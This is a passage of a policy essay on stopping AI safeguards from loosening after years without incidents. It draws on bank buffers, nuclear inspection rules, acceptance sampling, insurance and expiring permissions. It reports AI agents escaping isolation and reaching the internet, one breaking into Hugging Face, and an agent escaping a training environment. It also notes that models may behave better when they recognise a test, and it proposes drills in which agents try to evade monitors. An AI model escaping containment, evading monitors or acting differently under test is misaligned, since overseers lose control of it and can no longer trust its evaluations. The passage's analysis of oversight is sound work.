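The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 weighted hours and scores 0.62 because it behaves less consistently on long tasks, though it refuses dangerous requests reliably. The laboratory must therefore block outgoing connections except to approved destinations, suspend the model's access to the pipeline until an independent audit, and stop adding users or tools. It must also pay for more independent testing. To make up the missing 412 weighted hours, it would need 412 hours from fully independent testers with complete access, or about 1,370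 from its own team.

Mehta blames partial disclosure for putting Model X in the strictest tier. But even if the laboratory disclosed everything about the tools, and autonomy was set at 0.70, the high estimate of reach would still give an ECAR of 5.25 × 10^25. To move Model X out of that tier, the laboratory would also have to resolve some of the uncertainty about reach.

### Two quiet years under three rules

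A simpler, invented example shows how the choice of indicator affects protection. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 hours of independent testing per model and goes two years without a serious incident. Capabilities grow by 20% in the first half-year, 60% in each of the next two, and 10% in the last.

- The incident rule cuts the hours by 10% after each quiet half-year.
- The growth rule requires 1,000 hours, plus 100 for every 10% of growth in the latest half-year.
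- The level rule raises the hours by half the growth rate each time and keeps the increase.

| Half-year | Capability (start = 100) | Incident rule | Growth rule | Level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 192 | 810 | 1,600 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 307 | 729 | 1,600 | 1,859 |
| 4 | 338 | 656 | 1,100 | 1,952 |

By the end, the level rule requires three times as many hours of testing as the incident rule. If a serious incident then doubled the incident rule's requirement, that requirement would still be a third lower than the level rule's.

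The growth rule avoids loosening while capabilities are rising quickly, but it requires fewer hours of testing in the last half-year than in the first, although the model is nearly three times as capable. The level rule avoids this problem, but its requirement may not rise fast enough. If the testing needed grew in full proportion to capability, the developer would need about 3,400 hours by the end.

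A sensible compromise would base the minimum requirement on the level of capability and add a temporary requirement based on growth. Mehta's system looks like this, since ECAR sets the base and the surge index adjusts it. But ECAR measures autonomy and reach on a moving scale, which weakens the base. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before, an existing frontier system's autonomy score could fall from 1 to 0.5. That would halve its ECAR even though it was as dangerous as before.

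The moving scale also affects the surge index. If every laboratory's leading system became twice as autonomous at the same time, their scores would stay the same, and the main part of the index would register only the growth in computing power. The two faster signals might detect the change. A fixed scale would be safer, because a moving baseline made America's unemployment trigger switch itself off, though Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry.

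### A surge that came and went

Anthropic began using its own surge indicator in April 2026, in the Mythos Preview system card (a report on the model's abilities and risks). Staff combined results from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of Anthropic's leading models over time and divided the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

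The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the point where the slope changed. That choice would have determined whether a rule that tightened safeguards whenever growth doubled took effect. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

Anthropic's threshold counts a doubling only if AI plausibly caused much of it, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Staff who worked on the advances attributed them to human research, although Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support publicly. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled overall progress, partly because testing new ideas also takes computing power.

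Those distinctions matter if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development, but much less for a buffer against misuse, because a model that is good at hacking is just as dangerous whether people or AI made the breakthrough behind it.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an online essay about the jump, raised the possibility that the jump was the start of a lasting acceleration. By September that no longer seemed likely. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably shifted the trend upward once, without making later progress faster. A buffer tied to growth would have risen in spring and could have fallen by autumn, even though the models kept the capabilities they had gained in the jump. As with the credit gap, nobody could tell at the time whether the faster growth would last.

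Another problem is that banks can get 12 months' notice of a higher buffer, which would be far too long for AI. Mehta would therefore measure growth over weeks or a few quarters, and tighten controls immediately when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. A shorter window is noisier but reacts faster. Suppose progress normally runs at one unit a month, then jumps to four units a month for two months. A six-month average is only 50% above normal after the first month and doesn't double until the end of the second. The company might have released the new model by then.

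### How far can regulators trust the numbers?

Mehta's system estimates both the danger and the protection, so it has no audited quantity like a bank's capital. Mehta replies that the risk weights for bank loans are also estimates and have still been useful. Requiring laboratories to record their estimates, tie them to specific controls and submit them to outside review would be better than having no estimates. This is a good argument for collecting the estimates, but a weaker one for relying on them to relax safeguards.

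Training compute is also becoming a less complete guide to what AI can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to improve a system without training a better model. Users can give it more computing power while it works on a problem, connect it to better tools, or combine it with restricted data. A small model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it was given more computing power for each problem. ECAR's autonomy score would reflect some gains from tools, but ECAR wouldn't rise just because someone gave the same model this extra computing power.

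Developers can't foresee every such improvement. Goemans and colleagues say developers are increasingly asking what someone with a given amount of money and time could get a model to do, rather than the most it could ever do. An indicator based on this would reflect the actual danger better, but it would need constant updating as tools improved.

The Hugging Face incident shows that ECAR can also understate risk when a model's isolation fails. A completely isolated model would have an ECAR near zero, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models. Suppose one of the models in OpenAI's hacking test had the same training compute as Model X, an autonomy of 0.9 and a minimum reach of 0.05. Its ECAR would be 1.35 × 10^25, far below the line for the strictest tier. That score would be based on the model being isolated, but the isolation failed in the test. Mehta's coordinator would recalculate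 the score if the model's reach changed, but somebody would first have to report that the agents had reached the internet and explain why it mattered.

Laboratories would also have good reason to manipulate the metrics, for example by understating a model's reach or training it to do well on the standard robustness tests. Banks have exploited their own risk models in this way. The final version of Basel III limits this by requiring that their estimates of risk-weighted assets be at least 72.5% of what a standard method gives.

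Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the laboratory's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. But regulators shouldn't copy the banks' 72.5% minimum without checking it. If the standard method gave an ECAR of 6 × 10^25, that minimum would still let a laboratory report 4.35 × 10^25 and avoid the strictest tier.

Companies might also rush to pass a milestone before stricter requirements took effect, or hide their progress. Mehta would discourage this by raising requirements gradually and establishing strong audit powers. The government could misuse the system, for example to spy on companies' research or demand secret access to their models. To prevent this, Mehta would limit what data the coordinator collects and how it can use them, and make legislators renew its powers periodically.

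Mehta takes seriously the objection that the proposal could create false assurance by giving AI governance "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make bank rules work. Mehta therefore proposes testing the metrics in exercises before relying on them. In one exercise, an insider would try to steal a model and observers would time the response.

This helps only if governments wait for the results. After 2008, bank regulators could easily use a negative credit gap as an excuse to do nothing, and governments could use a low surge index the same way for AI. Until the exercises are done, it would be safer to let the index trigger extra safeguards but not justify removing any.

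### What could "release" mean?

Regulators can release a bank's capital buffer in a crisis, but relaxing AI safeguards in the same way would reduce monitoring and testing when a developer usually needs them most.

Mehta would instead release the extra safeguards in calm periods of slow progress. Mehta points out that this is possible even if capabilities never fall, because the pace of progress can still vary. But if the pace stayed constant, the index would give no reason to relax anything. Mehta also argues that rules that visibly relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only get stricter. That may be true, but only the temporary extra safeguards should be relaxed, because slower progress doesn't make existing models safer.

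A reserve of people and computing power would be closer to a bank buffer. Suppose a developer has 100 safety reviewers, 20 of whom normally work on projects that can wait. In an emergency, it could move those 20 to monitoring, raising the number of active reviewers from 80 to 100. The reserve would shrink, as a bank's capital does, but protection would increase. OpenAI moved staff to security and safety after the Hugging Face incident, but with a planned reserve, staff could be moved faster and managers wouldn't have to decide during a crisis whose work to interrupt.

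Sometimes it makes sense to lift a restriction. Anthropic monitored its partners' use of Mythos Preview for signs of misuse but didn't automatically block suspicious exchanges, because the partners were using the model to find and fix security flaws. It planned to block clearly prohibited uses in general releases of models with strong hacking abilities. During a wave of cyberattacks, a regulator could similarly give vetted defenders more access while keeping the restrictions on everyone else.

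### Making developers hold money in reserve

Financial reserves are one protection that AI developers, like banks, could run down. Chatwell, who used to work in banking, proposes capital requirements for AI developers based on the risk that their models are misaligned. In an illustrative version, developers would hold 1–3% of their revenue from a narrow system whose outputs they can mostly verify, 5–10% for a general model that has passed outside tests, and 20–35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

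A developer with $10 billion of revenue from an unverifiable model would have to hold at least $2 billion. If holding that money cost 8% a year, the developer would lose $160 million annually. Showing that the model belonged in the middle category would at least halve that cost, so the developer would have a reason to invest in alignment and testing even in years without accidents.

It is hard to decide which category a model belongs in. Nobody has a reliable measure of misalignment, and a rule based on revenue would miss a dangerous model that the company used only internally. The reserve itself also would not prevent harm.

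A reserve might also be far too small. Lawfare notes that a company's liability can't exceed what it can pay. If a company could pay at most $50 billion and caused $500 billion of damage, its victims would bear the other $450 billion. A reserve of $2 billion or $3.5 billion would barely reduce that loss.

Insurance could spread the cost more widely. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear power industry's. It would cover liability for events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Insurers would have a financial reason to study near misses and to monitor developers in years without serious incidents.

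But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a developer might insure itself through a company it owns, which would accept whatever risks its parent wanted to take. A strict insurance requirement could also stop AI development if no insurer offered cover. One solution would be for developers to insure one another, as nuclear operators eventually did.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a defined AI disaster occurred. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that investors would want 10–14% interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350 million to $500 million. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and $500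 million would cover 0.25% of a $200 billion loss.

The price of such bonds could provide a market signal that AI governance now lacks, but it might be procyclical. Suppose investors want six times the expected loss, so a developer pays them 12% when the expected loss is 2%. If several quiet years led investors to halve their estimate to 1%, the developer would pay only 6%. Its protection would become cheaper while its models became more capable. AI Frontiers proposes adding a surcharge based on an independent assessment of each developer's safety practices. To counter the cycle, that assessment would also have to account for how capable the developer's models had become.

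## Which rules could hold without a reliable indicator?

Some safety rules work without a good measure of AI risk, because they require a minimum amount of checking or specify in advance what evidence would justify less checking. These rules can slow the erosion of safety margins, but governments have recently loosened some of the best precedents for them. American nuclear regulators kept a minimum level of reactor inspection almost unchanged for 25 years, then cut it by more than a third in March 2026.

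### A minimum that a good record can't reduce

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carries out "baseline" inspections at every large nuclear plant, and at least two of its inspectors work permanently at each site. A well-run plant can avoid extra inspections, but good performance doesn't reduce the baseline.

The NRC rates problems green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious, and uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide on extra inspections. The version it issued in May (NRC, 2026) has five main columns. In the table below, the last column is an invented AI equivalent.

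| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC's response | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green results only, or a white problem that the operator found itself | Full baseline inspections | Minimum testing, with outside evaluators on site |
| 2 | White problems | Inspection of how the operator diagnosed them | Outside review of the safeguard that failed |
| 3 | One yellow problem | Wider inspection, including NRC's own check of how far the problem extends | Outside review of all similar tests |
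| 4 | Several yellow problems or one red | Broad inspection, review of the safety culture, written commitments | Limits on new training until the developer has fixed the causes |
| 5 | NRC no longer trusts the operator to run the plant safely | Shutdown order | Order to stop running the model |

Under the AI version, the unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 could have triggered an outside review seven weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The review would have required someone to report the problem, but no judgement about whether AI risk in general was rising.

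Policymakers and AI companies are already discussing permanent evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. OpenAI supports the proposal, and Amodei has proposed giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's.

A fixed minimum budget for testing AI models would fall behind as the models improved. Regulators could instead require developers to spend the larger of a fixed amount and a share of what the model cost to train. If the share were 1% and the training cost rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, the required testing budget would rise from $10 million to $30 million. Training cost is a crude guide to danger, but auditors can check it, and the fixed amount would still apply if training became cheaper.

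### How the nuclear minimum fell

The NRC's minimum was about 2,165 inspection hours a year at each site in 2000, and it was still 2,012 before the latest changes. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (NRC, 2026) reports that the plants had become much safer in the meantime. Events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, sudden reactor shutdowns had happened about half as often as in the oversight programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. NRC staff proposed cutting the minimum by 38%, to about 1,250 hours.

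The commissioners approved the cut on 25 March 2026. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* begins its explanation by "recognizing 25 years of safe operations". The commissioners lowered the minimum in response to the whole industry's good record, though no single plant's good record had been enough to lower it. Few regulators have so openly cited a lack of incidents as a reason to inspect less.

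The NRC had better evidence than the absence of a disaster. It counted near misses, and *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* also credits physical improvements to the plants, including equipment that operators added after the 2011 Fukushima accident. That equipment will still be there when inspectors visit less often. But politics affected the timing. Congress had told the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order in May 2025 required it to reduce unnecessary burdens. That July, before the commissioners voted on the larger cut, inspectors began to check the minimum number of items in each procedure instead of the usual number.

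The record also dates from before the NRC cut inspections, so it can't show what will happen after the cuts. The NRC cut several inspections partly because they rarely found anything, but operators may have kept those areas in order because they expected an inspection. In *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, Nilsen quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant problems the plants had missed, but who did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

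The NRC could have learned more by first cutting inspections at half the sites and comparing the results. Instead, its staff asked to cancel a planned review of the previous engineering inspections, which were about three years into their first four-year cycle. The staff asked to review the new version two years after it starts.

The NRC is also raising its threshold for recording minor problems, so its reports will list fewer of them even if the plants stay the same. Anyone who later counts those findings could mistake the drop for an improvement. The staff relied mainly on shutdowns and other more objective measures this time, and future reviewers would have to do the same.

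### Earning lighter checks

People are likely to attack a fixed minimum once it looks excessive. Another approach is to agree in advance on what would justify lighter checks and what would bring back the stricter ones. Weaver wrote that the NRC could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly, but gave no figure that would require it to. Factories have long used more exact rules.

ISO 2859-1, an international standard, covers goods that a customer buys in batches. The customer tests a sample from each batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. Inspection can be normal, tightened (with a stricter test for acceptance) or reduced (usually with a smaller sample). SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a manual for testing equipment, give the rules for moving between them:

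- Two rejections within five consecutive batches move inspection from normal to tightened.
- Five acceptances in a row move it back to normal.
- A "switching score" of 30 allows reduced inspection, if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.
- A single rejection ends reduced inspection.
- Five rejections under tightened inspection stop the scheme altogether.

In the simplest plans, each accepted batch adds 2 points to the switching score and a rejection resets it to zero. A supplier needs 30 points, or 15 accepted batches in a row, to qualify for reduced inspection. An invented run of 52 batches illustrates this, assuming the authority agrees to each relaxation.

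| Batches | Result | Inspection level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | All accepted | Normal | Score reaches 30, so inspection becomes reduced |
| 16–22 | All accepted | Reduced | No change |
| 23 | Rejected | Reduced | Back to normal, with a score of zero |
| 24–27 | All accepted | Normal | Score reaches 8 |
| 28 | Rejected | Normal | Score returns to zero |
| 29 | Accepted | Normal | Score reaches 2 |
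| 30 | Rejected | Normal | Second rejection in three batches, so inspection becomes tightened |
| 31 | Accepted | Tightened | No change |
| 32 | Rejected | Tightened | The run of acceptances starts again |
| 33–37 | All accepted | Tightened | Five in a row, so inspection becomes normal |
| 38–52 | All accepted | Normal | Score reaches 30, so inspection becomes reduced |

The supplier lost its lighter inspection after one bad batch and needed 29 more batches to get it back. The rules are also lopsided because ISO (1999), an earlier edition of the standard, describes tightening as protection for the consumer and relaxing as an incentive that the authority may offer but the supplier can't demand. ISO kept the switching rules in its 2026 edition.

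An AI developer could treat each week as a batch. Suppose testers hide 1,000 simulated attacks in a model's ordinary traffic every week, and the week passes if the safeguards stop at least 990. After 15 passing weeks, the testers could cut the number of attacks to 400 a week. One failed week would return it to 1,000, and each new model would also start at 1,000.

Fifteen weeks is about three and a half months, so a developer that replaced its model every three months would never qualify for lighter checks. That seems right, because it would never have a long record with any one model. ISO intended its rules mainly for a series of batches long enough for the switching to work.

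The method suits common failures much better than rare ones. By the rule of three, 15 good batches rule out only a rejection rate above about 20%, so the record is too short to justify relaxing protection against a catastrophe. A model might also behave better if it recognises a test, which isn't a risk when inspecting screws. Testers can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of real sessions too, and a fixed minimum can limit the damage if the problem remains.

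### Permissions that run out

A developer may have a good reason to switch off a safeguard for a while, but the safeguard may stay off after that reason no longer applies. If the exception expires automatically, the safeguard comes back on unless somebody makes the case again for keeping it off.

The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides in this way. A first approval normally lasts up to ten years, and the manufacturer must then submit up-to-date evidence to renew it. But the Commission can extend an approval if the review is late through no fault of the manufacturer. When the approval for the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, the Commission extended it by a year because the scientific review wasn't ready, then renewed it for ten years. An expiry date does little if the approval automatically continues when the regulator is late.

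For AI, an exception could expire after 90 days or when a more capable model arrives, whichever comes first. OpenAI was running hacking tests without some of its usual protections when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Under an expiring exception, staff would have had to justify that practice again with evidence about the new models, and delay the tests if reviewers needed more time.

Barkett and colleagues recommend two habits that would make such renewals more useful. Before a deployment, staff would imagine that it had failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. Managers would also have to answer safety objections in writing, for review by someone outside the launch's chain of command.

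Renewals can still become a formality. If reviewers approve all 40 requests they receive in a year, the requests may all be good, or the reviewers may not be reading them. A company could find out by including a few requests with serious flaws, just as it can plant faults to test its inspectors. It could also send a random sample of renewals to outside reviewers.

OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on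 whether people could still monitor what models do.

This would rightly keep a limit in place until somebody had evidence for raising it. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. In a commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

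OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But better tools could make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. The requirement to show new safeguards could hold without this measure if it applied to every new frontier model and every major new set of tools.

### Paying for oversight in lean years

All of these rules need people to carry them out, so a legislature can weaken them by cutting the budget without changing the law. One remedy is to charge the regulated companies for their oversight. Another is to set the budget by a formula that stays in force until legislators vote to change it.

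The NRC shows the limits of the first remedy. The companies it regulates pay nearly all of its budget in fees, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend, and the president influences how it is run. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) quotes commissioner Bradley Crowell telling senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59.

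A funding formula gives more protection. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs. The bureau therefore didn't have to bargain with Congress over its budget every year. But the formula couldn't stop a majority determined to shrink the bureau from lowering the limit to 6.5% in July 2025.

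If the leading American AI developers together had revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy on it for federal testing would raise $100 million. That is ten times CAISI's recent annual budget and more than IFP's highest estimate of what the centre needs. The money would also grow with the industry. A tax on profits would be less reliable, because many AI developers have made losses for years. The EU, for example, caps the supervision fee for large online platforms at 0.05% of their worldwide profits, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing.

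Barkett and colleagues would object to any arrangement in which developers fund their own evaluators, since an evaluator may go easy on a customer. A compulsory levy reduces this risk if all the money goes into one fund and developers can't choose their evaluator or withhold payment. But an agency that depends on levies from a few very large companies might still hesitate to stop their work, because its own income would fall. Legislators could therefore guarantee the agency a minimum budget from general taxes.

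Another objection is that voters should be able to shrink an agency that wastes money or abuses its powers. A formula that runs for five years and then needs a public review would leave them that choice, while preventing cuts based on a single quiet year or difficult budget.

### Evidence when no accident happens

Near-miss reports and drills help with a different problem: people have little to learn from when nothing goes wrong. Pilots can avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation by reporting it to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it isn't available to pilots whom the authorities have found in violation in the previous five years.

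A reporting system for AI could offer similar protection to staff who report an escape attempt, a failed safeguard or a model that hid what it was doing. The reports would go to a body that had no power to punish them. The NRC's matrix also gives companies an incentive to look for problems, since an operator that finds a white problem itself stays in the best column. AI regulators could likewise go easier on a developer that found and disclosed its own near miss than on one that left outsiders to find it.

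Unlike reports, drills don't depend on people noticing a problem and wanting to mention it. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, describes how mock attackers tested the guards at American nuclear plants. By 1998 they had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those tested, the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Counting real attacks would not have revealed these failures. More recently, about 5–10% of plants have failed each year.

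Those results embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the drills. The NRC stopped them in the summer of 1998, then had to restart them after its staff leaked their concerns to the press. It was still planning to let plants run their own drills when terrorists struck on 11 September 2001. In 2005, Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to run drills. Yet in April 2026 the commissioners decided to phase out the NRC-run drills by 2028 and have NRC staff observe drills run by the plants instead (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, Nuclear News, 2026). Lyman, who has campaigned for stricter nuclear security for decades, calls the decision legally dubious.

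In an AI drill, a tester might pose as an employee and try to copy a model's weights, or an agent might follow instructions to evade its monitors in a sealed system. If a developer's staff caught 19 of 20 such attempts one year and 12 of 20 the next, the company would have strong evidence that its protection had weakened, even if nobody was harmed. Twenty drills can't reveal a small decline, however. Developers would also learn to prepare for familiar scenarios, so outsiders should choose the scenarios and keep the dates secret from most of the staff.

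Publishing the results could also be dangerous, because it would show attackers which defences fail. A regulator could publish each company's overall success rate and keep the methods confidential.

### Who can bind whom?

A voluntary rule binds a company only as long as the company wants to keep it. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and no outsider had the power to stop it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies resist precise triggers because these limit managers' freedom and weaken their position in negotiations with regulators and rivals. A trigger that fires too often also loses credibility and creates pressure to relax it.

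Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for a range of emergencies, including their threshold for acting and the resources they would use. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, which would be improved through drills and real incidents. Companies could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own threshold was met.

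A bond has to be large to change a company's decision. Suppose that a three-month pause would cost a developer $3 billion. If the bond were only $500 million, the developer would save $2.5 billion by breaking its promise to pause. If the judges also had only a 50% chance of finding that the trigger had been met, the bond would have to exceed $6 billion. That uncertainty is realistic, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. A bond would work better for a promise that is easy to check, such as reporting an escape within 24 hours.

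Mengesha thinks disclosing the plans might help a great deal, even without legal force. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest why. When players don't know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they stop contributing enough to avoid it, partly because they no longer expect the others to contribute. If developers knew how their rivals planned to respond to a shared warning, each might have less reason to fear pausing alone. But the plans could also reveal that rivals don't intend to pause. Mengesha thinks Anthropic's earlier clause on rivals was the right kind of conditional commitment, but objects that it made a rival's behaviour grounds for lowering safeguards.

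Companies do sometimes accept a disadvantage without being forced to. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, at what the company called "a real competitive cost". This shows that a company can act on a fresh warning, but it is weaker evidence that a promise would hold after several years without a serious incident.

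| Who makes the rule | Whom it binds | Who can loosen it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Itself | Its own leaders | Rivals may gain when it keeps its promise |
| An industry body | Its members | Its board | Members may leave or control it |
| Rivals, by agreement | Those who sign | Any of them, by leaving | Cheating is hard to detect |
| A legislature | Every company the law covers | A later majority, or lax enforcement | It can't bind developers outside its reach |

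Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht, who cites CNN. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, but American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels may therefore have to close. An AI body that developers could freely leave would have much less power.

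Testing alone doesn't make anyone fix a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers also need common standards, a way to tell the right people about a failed check, and rules that require the company to fix the problem.

Rivals could also hold one another to rules directly. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Competitors have a strong incentive to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them or steal ideas. Competition law might prevent companies from agreeing on how fast to develop their products unless a government allowed it. In calling for shared limits, OpenAI recognised that a careful company may fall behind if it acts alone. It has separately said that developers need shared standards on when to slow down or stop.

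A law is the best way to bind companies that don't want to take part. It also makes loosening the rules more visible, since legislators usually have to vote on a change. But the NRC's commissioners decided to hand the nuclear drills to the plants even though Congress had written the agency's role into law. Legislators could make a safety rule harder to bypass by defining its key terms, giving affected people a right to sue, and requiring the regulator to publish its evidence well before any cut takes effect.

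### The costs of rules that resist loosening

A rule that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct. NRC staff found that repeated inspections of the same engineering areas brought diminishing returns, and an AI test can become useless much faster. If a law had required a particular set of biology questions, developers might still be paying to run that test years after every model had learned the answers. Legislators can avoid some of this by requiring a fixed amount of independent testing and letting the testers choose their methods, so they can drop an outdated test without reducing the total effort.

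Testing also costs small developers a larger share of their revenue. If testing a model costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. A minimum requirement for everyone could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Regulators could exempt models that are clearly well behind the frontier and use the industry levy to pay for testing at small companies. They couldn't safely exempt a company just because it was small, since a small team might still build a dangerous system.

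Delay can also lead to deaths. If a medical AI system would prevent 500 deaths a month, a testing rule that holds it back for two months leads to 1,000 deaths. If the testing reduces the chance of an accident that would kill 50,000 people by one percentage point, it saves 500 lives on average. It would have to reduce that chance by at least two points to make up for the delay. Giving hospitals early access under close supervision would reduce the number of deaths during the delay, so a regulator shouldn't treat full release and no release as the only options.

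Finally, people stop supporting rules that seem pointless. The NRC's baseline inspection hours hardly changed from 2000 until 2025 while the plants improved, and then the agency cut them by 38% under political pressure. If the NRC had made small reductions along the way, each with a published test and a clear condition for reversing it, the remaining inspections might have been easier to defend. But the industry might also have easily won one reduction after another, leading to the same result sooner. The acceptance-sampling rules guard against this better than the NRC did, because a single rejected batch during reduced inspection brings back normal inspection.
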